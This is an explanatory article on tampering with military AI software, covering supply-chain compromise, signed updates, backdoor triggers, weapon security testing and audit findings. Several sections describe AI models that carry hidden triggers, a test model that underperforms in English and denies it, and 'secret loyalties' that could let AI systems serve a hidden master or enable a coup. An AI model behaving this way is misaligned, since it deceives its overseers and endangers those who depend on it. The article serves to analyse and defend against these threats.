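# Tampering with the software of military AI: compromised updates, rootkits and pre-delivery sabotage

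## What software integrity means for a military AI system

Tampering with the software of military AI is the deliberate alteration of the code, firmware, chips or trained models inside a weapon or a military support system. It can happen before the armed forces receive the system or years afterwards, through an update or a repair. The owner installs the altered part along with everything else, so the attacker does not have to break through the owner's defences. Russian intelligence used an update from the company SolarWinds to reach the US agency that oversees the nuclear stockpile. It used another update to disable modems of the satellite provider Viasat on the first day of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Paulus (2025) argues from such cases in *An Achilles Heel of Today's Armed Forces* that even the best-protected military can be compromised through its suppliers.

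These attacks damage software integrity, the property that a system runs exactly the code, data and model its owner approved. Approved software has integrity even if it contains a dangerous bug, but a supplier who installs an improvement without asking breaks that integrity, however well meant the change. Approval also has to be informed. If a supplier's employee hides a function in a program before the army accepts it, the program lacks integrity, because the army approved it as described, without the hidden function.

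US policy now applies much the same test to AI. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs national security agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or degrade an AI system that US personnel depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

### An example drone

In a hypothetical system, an army buys small armed drones that search an area by camera. A trained model on each drone sorts what the camera picks up into classes such as tank, truck or ambulance. Likely targets appear on a screen at a ground station, where an operator confirms or rejects each one before the drone attacks. The ground station downloads new software from the manufacturer's update server and loads it onto the drones.

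From the bottom up, the drone has these layers:

- chips: the processor, memory, camera sensor and radio
- firmware: low-level software, stored in each device, that starts the device and controls its hardware
- the operating system, which shares the processor and memory among programs
- control code, which flies the aircraft, keeps it inside its assigned area and handles the release of the weapon
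- model weights: the learned numbers that determine how the trained model behaves
- mission data: maps, area boundaries, radio frequencies and the list of target types for the day

The upper layers depend on the lower ones. The operating system relies on firmware to start it and to provide information about the hardware, so altered firmware can give it false information, and a security program running on top may then find nothing wrong. The weights are hard to check for a different reason. They are millions of numbers, not instructions that an engineer can read line by line as with control code, and a malicious set looks much like a legitimate one.

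The drone's software begins in development, when engineers write the code and train the model. According to Paulus, many programs consist mostly of ready-made components, and almost all software products contain open-source parts, usually written by people the vendor does not know. Next, the build turns the source code into the installable program. Delivery follows, often through a firm that combines parts from several suppliers. In service, the drones receive updates every few weeks and fresh mission data before each flight. When one breaks, a technician swaps a circuit board or reloads the software from a laptop. The software supply chain consists of all the people, components, tools and services involved in these steps, including the technician's laptop.

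AI lengthens that chain. RUSI's *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a 2026 commentary by Melina Beykou for the London defence institute, lists specialised chips, cloud infrastructure, datasets and pre-trained models among the parts of an AI supply chain. Beykou notes that the buyer of an AI product knows little or nothing about how its developers trained the model or what data they used. The public platform Hugging Face hosted more than 2.5 million models by February 2026. If the drone's manufacturer had started from one of those, the army would inherit whatever its original trainers put into it.

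### Integrity, secrecy and availability

Security specialists usually treat integrity as one of three properties, alongside confidentiality (secrecy) and availability. The White House memorandum defines AI security as the protection of all three "from design through deployment". A spy who copies the drone's model weights breaches confidentiality but leaves integrity intact, because the drone still runs the approved model. If the update server goes offline the night before an operation, the army loses availability, but confidentiality and integrity are unaffected.

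A loss of secrecy, integrity or availability tends to lead to another. Stealing the manufacturer's signing key breaches only secrecy, but the thief can then use the key to pass off altered software as genuine. The Viasat attack breached integrity, and the result was a loss of availability. Measures that protect one property can also weaken another. If the army grounds every drone that fails an integrity check, an enemy who learns of the rule can ground the fleet by corrupting one unimportant file on each aircraft, without gaining control of any of them.

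### Telling tampering apart from other failures

Tampering means changing a system's model, code or mission data without approval. Other problems can produce the same symptoms. Suppose a drone flies over a tank and the operator's screen stays empty. An enemy transmitter may be jamming the radio link, so that the model marked the tank but the mark never arrived. In that case the software is exactly as the army approved it, and the problem ends when the jamming stops. The tank's crew may instead have covered the vehicle with a pattern that the model mistakes for a shed. This deceives an unaltered system, and it works on every drone that carries the same model. Or the manufacturer may have trained the model on summer photographs and it is now January, in which case the approved model is poor.

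A drone operator looking at an empty screen cannot tell whether the cause is tampering, jamming, deception or an ordinary fault. An investigator can learn more by comparing the files on the drone with the approved copies. A mismatch points to tampering or a damaged file, while a match points towards jamming, deception or an ordinary fault. The comparison fails if the software was altered before approval, because the approved copy then contains the same change. It also cannot reveal intent, since a programmer working for a foreign service can plant a flaw that looks exactly like a careless mistake. Investigators then need evidence about the programmer to tell sabotage from a fault.

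### Hashes and digital signatures

Comparing large files bit by bit is slow and requires having a trusted copy at hand, so engineers compare hashes instead. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. The widely used function SHA-256 turns the word "hello" into a string of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. For "Hello", with a capital letter, the string begins 185f8db3. The input can also be a several-gigabyte file of model weights, and altering one number in it changes the hash just as thoroughly. The designers of such functions aim to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash.

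A hash alone does not protect an update, because someone who can replace the file on the server can usually replace the published hash too. Manufacturers therefore add a digital signature, a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a secret key approved the file. The following example uses unrealistically small numbers to show how RSA, a common signature method, works.

1. The manufacturer multiplies two primes, 3 and 11, to get 33. It publishes 33 together with the number 3, and the drone stores both. It keeps the number 7 secret. The pair 3 and 7 works because 3 × 7 = 21 leaves remainder 1 on division by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20.
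2. Suppose the hash of the update, shrunk for the example, is 4. The manufacturer computes 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.
3. The drone receives the update and the signature. It computes 16³ = 4,096 and divides by 33, which leaves 4. It also hashes the update itself, gets 4 as well, and installs the file.
4. An attacker changes the update, and its hash becomes 5. The old signature still yields 4, so the drone refuses the file. The correct signature would now be 14, and computing it takes the secret number 7.

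Anyone can split 33 into 3 and 11 and work out the 7. Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long so that splitting them is impractical.

The signature check confirms that the key holder approved the file and that nobody changed it afterwards, but it can't detect earlier tampering. If an intruder alters the program during the build, the manufacturer will unknowingly sign the altered program and every drone will accept it. Someone who steals the key can sign any file. The check also relies on code in the drone's own firmware, which an attacker could alter too. The limit is even more serious for the model, because a signature protects the weights only from the moment of signing, and a backdoor trained into them earlier passes every signature check.

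### Where the supply chain lets attackers in

Alexandra Paulus, who works on cybersecurity at the German research institute SWP, sorts software supply-chain risk into four categories. The first is attack by outsiders, who have no part in making or maintaining the product but break into a company that does, in order to reach a customer further down the supply chain. For the drone, this would be an intruder on the update server.

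Insider attacks come from people or firms that already belong to the supply chain. An employee may turn against the company or work for a foreign service, a hostile government may gain control of a supplier, or a subcontractor may employ citizens of an adversary state whom that state can pressure. In open-source projects, outsiders can become insiders by volunteering. SWP (2025) describes how one or more unknown people took over maintenance of XZ Utils, a small component present on most Linux servers, between 2022 and 2024 and inserted a backdoor. The backdoor was discovered before it did damage only because of a series of coincidences.

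The other two categories, mistakes and lack of maintenance, need no attacker. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike mistakenly sent out a faulty automatic update that crashed an estimated 8.5 million devices. The Pentagon was a customer, though officials said its operations were not affected. Lack of maintenance is a risk for Ukraine's F-16 fighters, which carry a radar jammer whose software needs regular updates to match the frequencies of enemy radars. Only the US Air Force can supply these updates, and they stopped when the United States briefly suspended military aid in March 2025.

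Mistakes and lack of maintenance are not tampering, but they make it easier. Mistakes leave vulnerabilities that intruders use, and unmaintained software accumulates known ones. An army that blocked all updates to its drones for fear of a malicious one would avoid part of the first category but fall into the fourth. Paulus recognises a milder form of this trade-off, in which testing each update before installing it makes the armed forces safer but slower.

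Armed forces are worse placed to deal with software tampering than a bank or a hospital, partly because altered weapon software can endanger lives directly and operations have to continue in conditions under which a civilian firm would shut down and repair. According to the full edition of the SWP paper, armed forces also depend on systems that belong to others, such as civilian infrastructure and allied networks, and so on supply chains that they do not know and cannot manage. They buy from a few specialised suppliers whose proprietary technology they cannot easily replace, so they have little leverage to demand better security. Their procurement rules were written for hardware and are slow and ill-suited to software.

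These are good reasons to think that a military loses more from a compromise and has fewer ways to prevent one. They do not show that attackers succeed more often against militaries, and the public record cannot settle that question because many incidents stay secret. Paulus also gives reasons not to overstate the threat. Bribing an insider may be easier than working through a supplier, and in wartime it is often cheaper and quicker to destroy a position with conventional weapons. Many large weapon platforms still have few connections to other systems, which gives attackers fewer ways to reach them, although the Stuxnet sabotage software did reach machines with no network connection.

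That last protection is shrinking. Under "software-defined defence", commanders would control large weapon platforms through a central software platform, and engineers would change what the equipment does by sending an update instead of rebuilding the hardware. Most armed forces are still far from this, but they are working towards it. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 sets software rules for what officials call "software-defined warfare". ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy* adds that the instruction requires military organisations to guard their automated build and delivery systems as critical infrastructure. These systems need protection because, if an update can give the drone a new class of target overnight, whoever controls the update server also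 controls what the drone looks for.

### Directive 3000.09

Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomy in weapons, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*). The original text listed "infiltration into the industrial supply chain" among the causes of failure (quoted by the Federation of American Scientists), and the January 2023 revision kept the list (Human Rights Watch, 2023).

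That revision, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a failure as "an actual or perceived degradation or loss of intended functionality", or the inability of a system to perform as intended or designed. Possible causes include human error, coding errors, cyber-attacks, supply-chain infiltration, jamming, spoofing (sending false signals) and decoys, so all the explanations for the empty screen count as failures. This broad definition suits a policy meant to prevent unintended engagements, which are uses of force against people or objects that commanders did not intend as targets. It is less useful for studying tampering because it depends on performance. A drone with a dormant backdoor performs as intended in every test and so has not failed under this definition, although it lost its integrity before leaving the factory.

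The Department of Defense requires designers to build in anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that an unintended engagement or outside interference could cause. Testers must probe the system repeatedly for cyber weaknesses and test later changes to confirm that critical safety features still work. The service that owns the weapon must monitor whether the weapon can still resist interference by unauthorised parties. For many autonomous weapons, senior officials check the protections before formal development and again before fielding. The example drone would not need that review, because an operator selects each target and so it counts as semi-autonomous, but the design and testing rules would still apply to it.

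The directive does not mention hashes or signed updates and leaves such details to other Pentagon instructions. It also may not cover all of the example system, because it excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. That could leave out separate software that picks targets for others to strike. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating that software as a weapon system in its own right.

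The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until about 3 September, to update the directive. It is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so a newer version may already exist.

The 2023 directive's duty to retest applies to changes that the programme office knows about, so an attacker's change reaches the testers only if another check has exposed it. The directive also requires testers to confirm that the algorithms of AI-equipped weapons "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", so that engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly. An intruder who reaches the update server or holds the signing key can alter the algorithms just as quickly.

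## How altered software could change what a weapon does

Someone who alters a weapon's software can change anything the software controls. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) divides attacks on AI models into sabotage, which makes the model worse at its job, and subversion, which trains the model to do something that serves the attacker, such as overlooking certain vehicles. Both are possible in the example drone, and their effects range from mild to grave.

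### Five effects on the example drone

The mildest change leaks information without affecting how the drone flies. Altered radio firmware could add the drone's position or camera images to its ordinary transmissions. At first the army loses only secrecy, but if the data reveal where the operators are, enemy artillery can kill them within minutes.

A drone that stops working does more immediate harm, but soldiers notice it at once and can fall back on other weapons. Finding the cause is harder, because a deliberate lockout can look like a flat battery or a failed sensor.

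Loss of accuracy is harder to notice. Suppose the approved model marks 90 of every 100 tanks and an altered one marks 80. A unit that flies past 20 tanks would miss, on average, two with the approved model and four with the altered one. But the approved model will miss four or more out of 20 about 13% of the time by chance, so one such result proves little. In battle, nobody knows how many tanks were there anyway. In a laboratory, engineers can run thousands of labelled pictures through the model and count the errors, which is why Banerjee and Aarne consider a general loss of performance fairly easy to detect.

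An attacker can evade a performance test by making the software underperform only under certain conditions. *Telling FIBS* (2026) describes a test model from the UK AI Security Institute that answers mathematics questions wrongly in English but correctly in Spanish, and denies underperforming when asked. An examiner who tested it only in Spanish would not detect the problem.

A drone that ignores its boundary can do damage in places its commanders never considered. An attacker could send it over friendly troops or a neutral country by altering the boundary coordinates in its mission data or the control code that enforces them. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains why such limits matter by comparing two weapons that home in on radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half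 minutes, while the Harpy drone can search for more than two and a half hours. The same targeting error is therefore more dangerous in a Harpy, because it has more time and space to find a wrong target.

The most serious changes affect what the drone treats as a target. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a drone that works normally until it sees a particular visual marker, then malfunctions or fails to attack. An enemy could protect its tanks from the whole fleet by painting that marker on them. Altered weights could also make the drone identify a friendly vehicle or an ambulance as a tank. Wyatt (2023), in *Examining Supply Chain Risks in Autonomous Weapon Systems and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a fully autonomous weapon has no human to notice that it has mistaken a civilian aircraft for a legitimate target. The example drone at least has an operator, who must approve each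 attack.

### Why an attacker would add a trigger

A drone that misbehaved from the first day would fail its acceptance tests. An attacker can avoid this with a backdoor, a hidden function that stays dormant until a particular input or condition, called the trigger, activates it. A trigger also lets the attacker delay the effect until it matters most, and if several countries fly the same drone, it can limit the damage to one country.

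Each kind of trigger has drawbacks for the attacker. A date trigger needs no contact with the drone, but the attacker has to guess months or years ahead when the war will start. A location trigger works well against an army that trains at home and fights elsewhere, though a single exercise in the wrong region would reveal the tampering. A radio signal lets the attacker choose the moment, but only works if it reaches the drones. Banerjee and Aarne also describe backdoors that require two triggers at once, so that they stay dormant during the developer's tests.

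In a civilian case, Polish trains built by Newag stopped running after independent workshops had serviced them. According to 404 Media's *Polish Hackers Repaired Trains the Manufacturer Artificially Bricked*, Newag had put code in the control systems that disabled a train if its GPS tracker showed that it had spent a certain number of days in an independent repair centre. Newag denies disabling the trains. Michał Kowalczyk, a security researcher who helped analyse the software, reports in *Locks in Newag trains* (2025) that his team found a secret button combination that unlocked the trains, and that the team was later sued.

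The workshop's mechanics and electricians could not find out what was keeping the Lower Silesian Railway's six longest trains out of service. Newag spoke of a "safety system", but the 20,000 pages of instructions did not mention one, according to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains*. Someone at the workshop then searched Google for "Polish hackers" and found Kowalczyk's group.

If the researchers are right, a location-based trigger went unnoticed in trains in regular service, and skilled mechanics looked for a broken part when the cause was in the code. But the alleged motive was commercial, and a train in a workshop is much easier to examine than a drone that has crashed behind enemy lines.

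### Why ordinary testing misses it

Suppose the trigger occurs by chance in one test flight in 100,000. Call this probability p. One flight misses the trigger with probability 1 − p, and n independent flights all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one flight sets it off is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 10,000 test flights, the chance of setting off the trigger is about 9.5%, so the army would still be more than 90% likely to approve the altered software. It would need about 300,000 flights for a 95% chance of setting off the trigger.

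Setting off the trigger during testing helps only if testers notice the effect. When tampering makes a drone ignore a tank, the result looks just like an ordinary miss. If testers recognise the effect half the time, their chance of catching it in 10,000 flights falls to about 4.9%.

The formula also assumes that the trigger turns up at random, and an attacker will try to choose one that doesn't. A date two years away never occurs in this year's tests, so p is zero and extra flights don't help. A secret radio code of 40 binary digits has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a billion random guesses would have roughly a 0.09% chance of finding it. Testers do better if they guess the kind of trigger, because they can then set the drone's clock forward or feed it false coordinates from likely war zones. Guessing the kind of trigger helps much less if it is a visual marker whose design they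 don't know.

Tests can miss even a well-known condition. Scharre recounts how eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific lost all their onboard computer systems when they crossed the international date line. Nobody had sabotaged the software, and the engineers knew about the date line, but their tests had not revealed what the software would do there.

Accidental errors are also so common that a tester who finds an error has little reason to suspect sabotage. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at the lowest rate, the F-35 fighter's more than 20 million lines of code would contain at least 2,000 errors.

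### One update, a thousand failures

Most mechanical faults affect one machine at a time. If each of 1,000 drones has an independent 1% chance of failing on a given day, the army will lose about ten a day, and more than 20 on fewer than one day in 500. The chance that all 1,000 will fail on the same day is practically zero. Commanders can cover these losses with spares.

Now suppose that the drones never break down but all run the same update, and there is a 1% chance that somebody has altered it to disable them. The average loss is still ten drones, but the army now has a 99% chance of losing none and a 1% chance of losing all 1,000. Spares would not help, because they run the same update. A compromised supplier can also affect all its customers at once, as Paulus notes, so allies who bought the same drone could lose theirs on the same day.

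Scharre argues that because identical autonomous weapons run identical software, a flaw in one probably exists in all of them. Soldiers make mistakes too, but thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way. Scharre therefore wants militaries to consider the total damage that all weapons of a type could do before anyone stopped them, as well as the damage from a single weapon. The worst case is "mass fratricide", in which large numbers of weapons turn on friendly forces.

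The report treats hacking, software bugs and unexpected conditions as possible causes of mass fratricide, and does not estimate how often any of them would lead to it. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 supports the claim that shared software fails everywhere at once, but it only made computers crash. A fleet of drones could attack its own side only if the drones were armed, in the air and close to friendly troops when the fault appeared.

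### Secret loyalties

With an ordinary backdoor, the attacker chooses the altered behaviour in advance. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, warn of AI systems with "secret loyalties", which would appear to serve their owner while advancing someone else's interests, much as a human spy does. Such a system would work out for itself how to help its hidden master, even in situations that nobody had foreseen. The example drone's model could not do this, because all it does is sort pictures. The argument concerns future AI that can plan and can replace soldiers. It has six premises:

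1. Armed forces will deploy such systems widely, because they fear falling behind their rivals.
2. Someone will be able to train a hidden loyalty into them. The likeliest person is an executive at a leading AI company, but a government official, a senior employee or a foreign adversary might also do it.
3. Few people will be in a position to notice. Once AI systems do the work of AI research, a chief executive could have them insert the loyalty without help from any human developer.
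4. The loyalty will spread. Secretly loyal systems inside the company can build it into their successors, including those that control weapons or help contractors to design them.
5. Military testers will fail to find it, because the company has more capable AI than they do or does not give them enough access to the model and its training data.
6. Controlling part of the armed forces will be enough to seize power. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin.

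If all six hold, someone outside the chain of command could use a country's own weapons to stage a coup.

Davidson and colleagues, writing in April 2025, present this as a danger from AI much more capable than the systems of that time. They judged that the deceptive behaviour researchers had so far trained into models was basic and easy to discover, and that inserting a secret loyalty into a prominent model would be very difficult. They also accept that detection may keep pace, since examiners can try huge numbers of inputs, analyse a model's internal activity and search its training data.

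Later laboratory work is less reassuring about detection. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained language models to favour a particular politician under narrow conditions and to act as normal assistants otherwise. Tests that relied only on the models' outputs found nothing unless the examiners already knew which politician the models favoured, and usually failed even then. Checks of the training data did flag suspicious examples. The models still fell far short of the improvising spy described in the argument, because their loyalty covered one narrow kind of situation and appeared less reliably in unfamiliar conversations. Lamerton and Roger also trained the loyalty into each model directly, so their result does not show whether one model could pass it on to the next, as the fourth premise requires.

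Banerjee and Aarne consider sophisticated secret loyalties the most severe long-term threat to AI integrity, but think that current models lack the intelligence, agency and awareness of their own situation to scheme for an attacker. They expect attacks on AI integrity to come mainly from foreign states and rate insiders as moderately likely attackers. They pay particular attention to executives, who can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. An army that relies on the company's assurances therefore has little protection against those executives.

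### Whether sabotage is worth the trouble

An attacker who could alter the drones might still decide not to. Sabotage may work only once, because after the first mass failure the army will ground the fleet and look for the cause. Banerjee and Aarne note that even states have a limited supply of secret software vulnerabilities and may not want to waste them on minor targets. These limits probably make sabotage rarer, but they also give an attacker good reason to wait for the start of a war, which is when Russia disabled the Viasat modems. Years of trouble-free flying are therefore weak evidence that the software is clean.

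Discovering tampering can also do damage. Banerjee and Aarne imagine that in 2028 an AI company learns its widely used coding assistant has been inserting hidden flaws for nine months. Its customers have to treat every system updated in that time as compromised. An army in that position might have to ground drones that had not been tampered with.

The effects of sabotage are hard to predict. The army may replace the model before the war begins, or the sabotage may be triggered near civilians and provoke retaliation that the attacker did not want. Someone who plants bad data on public websites, a method Banerjee and Aarne call "spray and pray", cannot be sure that a developer will train on it. An insider who can study the developer's data filters is more likely to succeed.

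This uncertainty matters most for the most serious effects. To make the example drone attack friendly troops, the attacker needs the trigger to work, a friendly vehicle to be in view and the operator to approve the strike. Keeping the drone from starting requires none of this. The public cases fit that pattern. The SolarWinds attack was used for spying, the Viasat attack cut communications, and the Polish trains stopped running.

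Bribery or bombing may also be cheaper than tampering with software, especially in wartime. In peacetime, however, an altered update may pass for a bug, while a bomb is an open act of war. States still risk exposure, and Banerjee and Aarne list diplomatic damage and retaliation among the things that deter them. An update can also reach every drone, not just those in one hangar. Bribery is often a way to tamper with software, since the person bribed may be the engineer who prepares the update.

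Wyatt argues that sabotage through a supplier appeals to small actors because cyber operations are cheap to start and can offset an opponent's expensive weapons. Banerjee and Aarne agree that terrorist groups might attempt it, but expect them to succeed less often than states because their limited skills restrict them to crude methods that are easier to detect. They think even states are unlikely for now to mount attacks that merely degrade AI models, partly because AI is not yet central to weapons development, but they expect the incentive to grow as that changes.

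### What an operator's approval can stop

If altered weights cause the example drone to label an ambulance as a tank, its operator can look at the camera picture and reject the target. Scharre describes how, during the Kosovo air campaign in April 1999, the weapons officer of an F-15E was using a missile's camera to guide it towards a suspected radar. What looked like a church steeple came into view, and three seconds before impact the officer steered the missile into an empty field. Requiring approval for every strike also gives people a chance to stop after the first mistake. Scharre compares the operator to the "circuit breakers" that halt trading when share prices fall too fast.

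Requiring an operator to approve each weapon release doesn't prevent a data leak or a drone that won't start. If the model fails to flag a tank, the operator has nothing to approve or reject. The drone's control code also enforces the approval step, so altered code could release the weapon without waiting for the operator.

Operators may also trust the machine too much. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence system misidentified a British Tornado aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The operator accepted the identification and authorised the shot, which killed the crew. Nobody had tampered with the system, but an Army investigation criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". Two of the Patriot's 11 engagements in that campaign brought down friendly aircraft. Even so, Scharre credits the operators with preventing something worse,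 because they quickly regained control once they saw it was not working properly.

Tampering makes the operator's job harder than it was in the Patriot case, because an attacker can falsify the evidence as well as the label. Scharre's argument for human control assumes that operators can make informed decisions, but the drone operator sees only what the software displays. Someone who controlled the ground station could show a tank where the camera had recorded an ambulance, much as Stuxnet showed plant operators normal readings while it damaged their machines. Differences among operators would then offer little protection, since a thousand operators who saw the same false picture would probably approve the same strike. An operator has a better chance of catching the deception with information from outside the system, such as a radio call from a soldier who can see the vehicle.

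## What security tests and infections reveal about military software

US military testers have shown that an outsider can take over what a weapon's operators see. In one security test, the test team controlled the operators' terminals, watched their screens in real time and could manipulate the system. Another team made a message appear telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Both examples come from *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress.

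Its auditors read security test reports on selected weapons that the Pentagon had tested between 2012 and 2017. The selection included at least one programme from each service and different types of system, such as aircraft, ships and communications equipment. They also interviewed military test organisations, the National Security Agency (NSA) and nine programme offices, each of which manages the purchase of one weapon. The auditors withheld the names of the weapons and left some details vague so that the study could be made public.

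### How quickly testers gained control

Nearly all the major weapon programmes that went through operational testing in those years had cyber vulnerabilities that could endanger a mission. Operational tests come late in development and help officials decide whether to field a weapon. In one case, two testers got into the system in an hour and gained full control of it in a day.

The testers rarely needed advanced methods. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software whose default password nobody had changed, so the testers looked it up on the internet. On another weapon, the designers had limited what each user could do but had left internal messages unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password and log in with them. Scanning a system, a basic step that most attackers would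 take, sometimes made parts of it shut down, and one team had to stop its test for safety reasons.

Some weapons did better. One satisfactorily kept out remote attackers, but not insiders or people who had physical access to the weapon without permission to use it. This weakness matters for tampering because insiders include repair technicians with laptops.

Operators often failed to notice the intruders. One team worked inside a system undetected for several weeks, and another escaped notice although it was deliberately "noisy". The warning software on one weapon detected the attack, but its indicator was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. When a team forced a system to reboot, its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. If the example drone's ground station crashes 20 times a month by itself and an attacker causes one more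 crash, a technician who investigates one of the 21 at random has less than a 5% chance of choosing the one the attacker caused.

Noticing an attack did not always help. The operators of one system tried to block the testers, who easily got around the block. The operators of another needed outside help to restore the weapon.

Some of the flaws were already known. One programme had corrected only 1 of 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment, and the testers used the same ones to take control again. Programme officials said they had worked out a solution but it had not reached the system, which they blamed on contractor error. In another test, the team exploited 10 vulnerabilities that earlier assessments had identified.

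Security updates can be delayed for reasons other than negligence. Officials at one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install updates within 21 days of release, but that fully testing one could take months. Testing matters more for a missile than for an email program because a faulty update could be catastrophic. Some weapons can also receive updates only at certain locations, so they may operate for long periods with known flaws.

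### Why programme officials doubted the results

Many programme officials told the auditors that their weapons were secure, including some whose weapons nobody had tested. When the auditors asked one agency for evidence, its officials listed the security controls they had installed. Such a list is weak evidence because controls can fail. In the tests, the weapon with unencrypted messages also had a control that limited each user's access, but that control did not stop the attack.

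Other officials objected to the tests, saying that the testers had received more information about the weapon, and more access to it, than an enemy would have. The test organisations and the NSA rejected this because real attackers do not face the testers' limits on time and money. The extra information and access partly make up for the months that a foreign service could spend on reconnaissance.

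A head start makes it easier to get in, so the one-hour break-in does not show how long an outsider would need. A test official made a similar point about cracked passwords, saying that the difference between a few hours and a few days matters little to an attacker with months to spare. But an attacker could exploit many of the flaws, such as default passwords, without inside knowledge.

The tests also left out much of what an attacker could try. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours with the system. The teams generally used basic to moderate methods and looked for the easiest way in rather than every possible one. One weapon depended on its contractor's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. Counterfeit parts were outside the scope of the tests GAO reviewed, and its auditors did not look closely at the security of contractors'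 premises or of microchips. The study therefore provides a lot of evidence about how well weapons resist intruders, but very little about whether a supplier had altered them beforehand.

### The record since 2018

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021), a follow-up study on contracts, reports that by March 2021 the Pentagon was testing its weapons' cybersecurity more. But some contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when awarded, and officials added only vague ones later. The omission is serious because a contractor has to deliver only what the contract specifies. The auditors reviewed five programmes: a radar, an anti-jammer, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. Defense Daily reports that three of the five contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when awarded, and that none set criteria for deciding whether the finished product met such requirements. If the army bought the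 example drone on these terms, it could have trouble rejecting one that accepted unsigned updates.

The Pentagon's independent test office, DOT&E (named for its head, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation), reported that relatively simple cyberattacks delivered by radio caused critical disruptions to missions in fiscal year 2023. Such attacks are directly relevant to drones, which need a radio link for an operator to approve their targets.

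DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rates six of 12 systems survivable, meaning able to withstand attack. It rates four not survivable and two partly survivable, mainly because of cyber vulnerabilities. The share rated survivable is higher than in the previous nine years, when it was 40 of 132 systems (30%), but 12 systems are too few to establish an improvement. If the underlying rate were still 30%, six or more of the 12 would be rated survivable about 12% of the time by chance. Survivability also covers threats such as missiles and jamming, so the ratings do not measure software security alone.

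Some of the tests that DOT&E relies on are incomplete. In fiscal year 2025 it rated the testing behind 16 of 26 system evaluations as adequate, six as partly adequate and four as inadequate. Cyber testers could not test some networks and subsystems. DOT&E's recommendations include cyber assessments of supply chains and of "software factories", the tools that programmes use to write, build and deliver their software. These assessments would fill an important gap, because a team that attacks only the finished weapon is unlikely to discover that an intruder altered the software while it was being built.

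Little information about such tests reaches the public. For example, the Navy tested the cyber defences of LRASM, an anti-ship missile that uses its own sensors to locate its target, in May 2025. It planned a final test, in which testers play the enemy, for the last three months of that year. When DOT&E issued its annual report, it did not have enough data to judge whether the missile could survive a cyberattack. It will give its assessment in a classified report.

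Programmes often test too late to fix problems cheaply. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), fewer major programmes than a year earlier completed key cybersecurity assessments before the milestones those assessments should inform. Of the 19 programmes on a fast track meant to last no more than five years, four had completed the recommended assessments on time or planned to, compared with three of 12 the year before. Several others had done different cybersecurity tests or scheduled them for later.

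The programmes to replace the B-52 bomber's engines and radar each plan to run two key cybersecurity tests after production has begun. Pentagon guidance in force during the audit recommended running them during development, when there is more time and money to fix the problems they uncover. The radar programme's officials defend their general approach by saying that the radar is a mature design already used on some fighters. This is a reasonable argument about reliability, but a mature design can still contain an undiscovered vulnerability, especially once engineers connect it to a different aircraft.

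Independent scrutiny has meanwhile become harder. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports the auditors' conclusion that staff cuts since May 2025 limit how broadly and deeply the test office can oversee weapons. Of the 48 programmes that GAO assessed in detail, 37 reported cuts to their own military, civilian or contract staff.

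### The Army's "very high risk" network

On 5 September 2025 Gabriele Chiulli, a US Army technology official responsible for authorising new systems, signed a blunt internal memo about Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a prototype network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. The defence company Anduril was building it under a $100 million contract, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms as partners. Anduril had announced a version working in a battlefield test eight weeks after winning the contract, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025).

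Chiulli wrote in the memo that the Army could not control who saw what on the network or see what users were doing. Chiulli added, in a line quoted by Mike Stone of Reuters, "we cannot verify that the software itself is secure". Chiulli concluded that the Army had to treat the platform as "very high risk" because an adversary was likely to gain "persistent undetectable access" to it. This judgement also covered the applications from other companies that ran on the platform.

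Anduril replied that the findings were an outdated snapshot of the programme. A Palantir spokesperson said that nobody had found vulnerabilities in the Palantir platform, Reuters reported. The Army said that it had mitigated several of the risks, Pomerleau reported in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

These replies are consistent with the memo. A prototype can have serious flaws in early September that are fixed within weeks, and Palantir's statement covers only its own part of a network that several companies built. But the Army and both companies had an interest in reassuring the public, and outsiders cannot check the repairs. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Army chose Anduril to lead the network's common data layer, with Palantir as its partner. The award implies that the Army was satisfied enough to continue,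 but it does not show that the network is secure.

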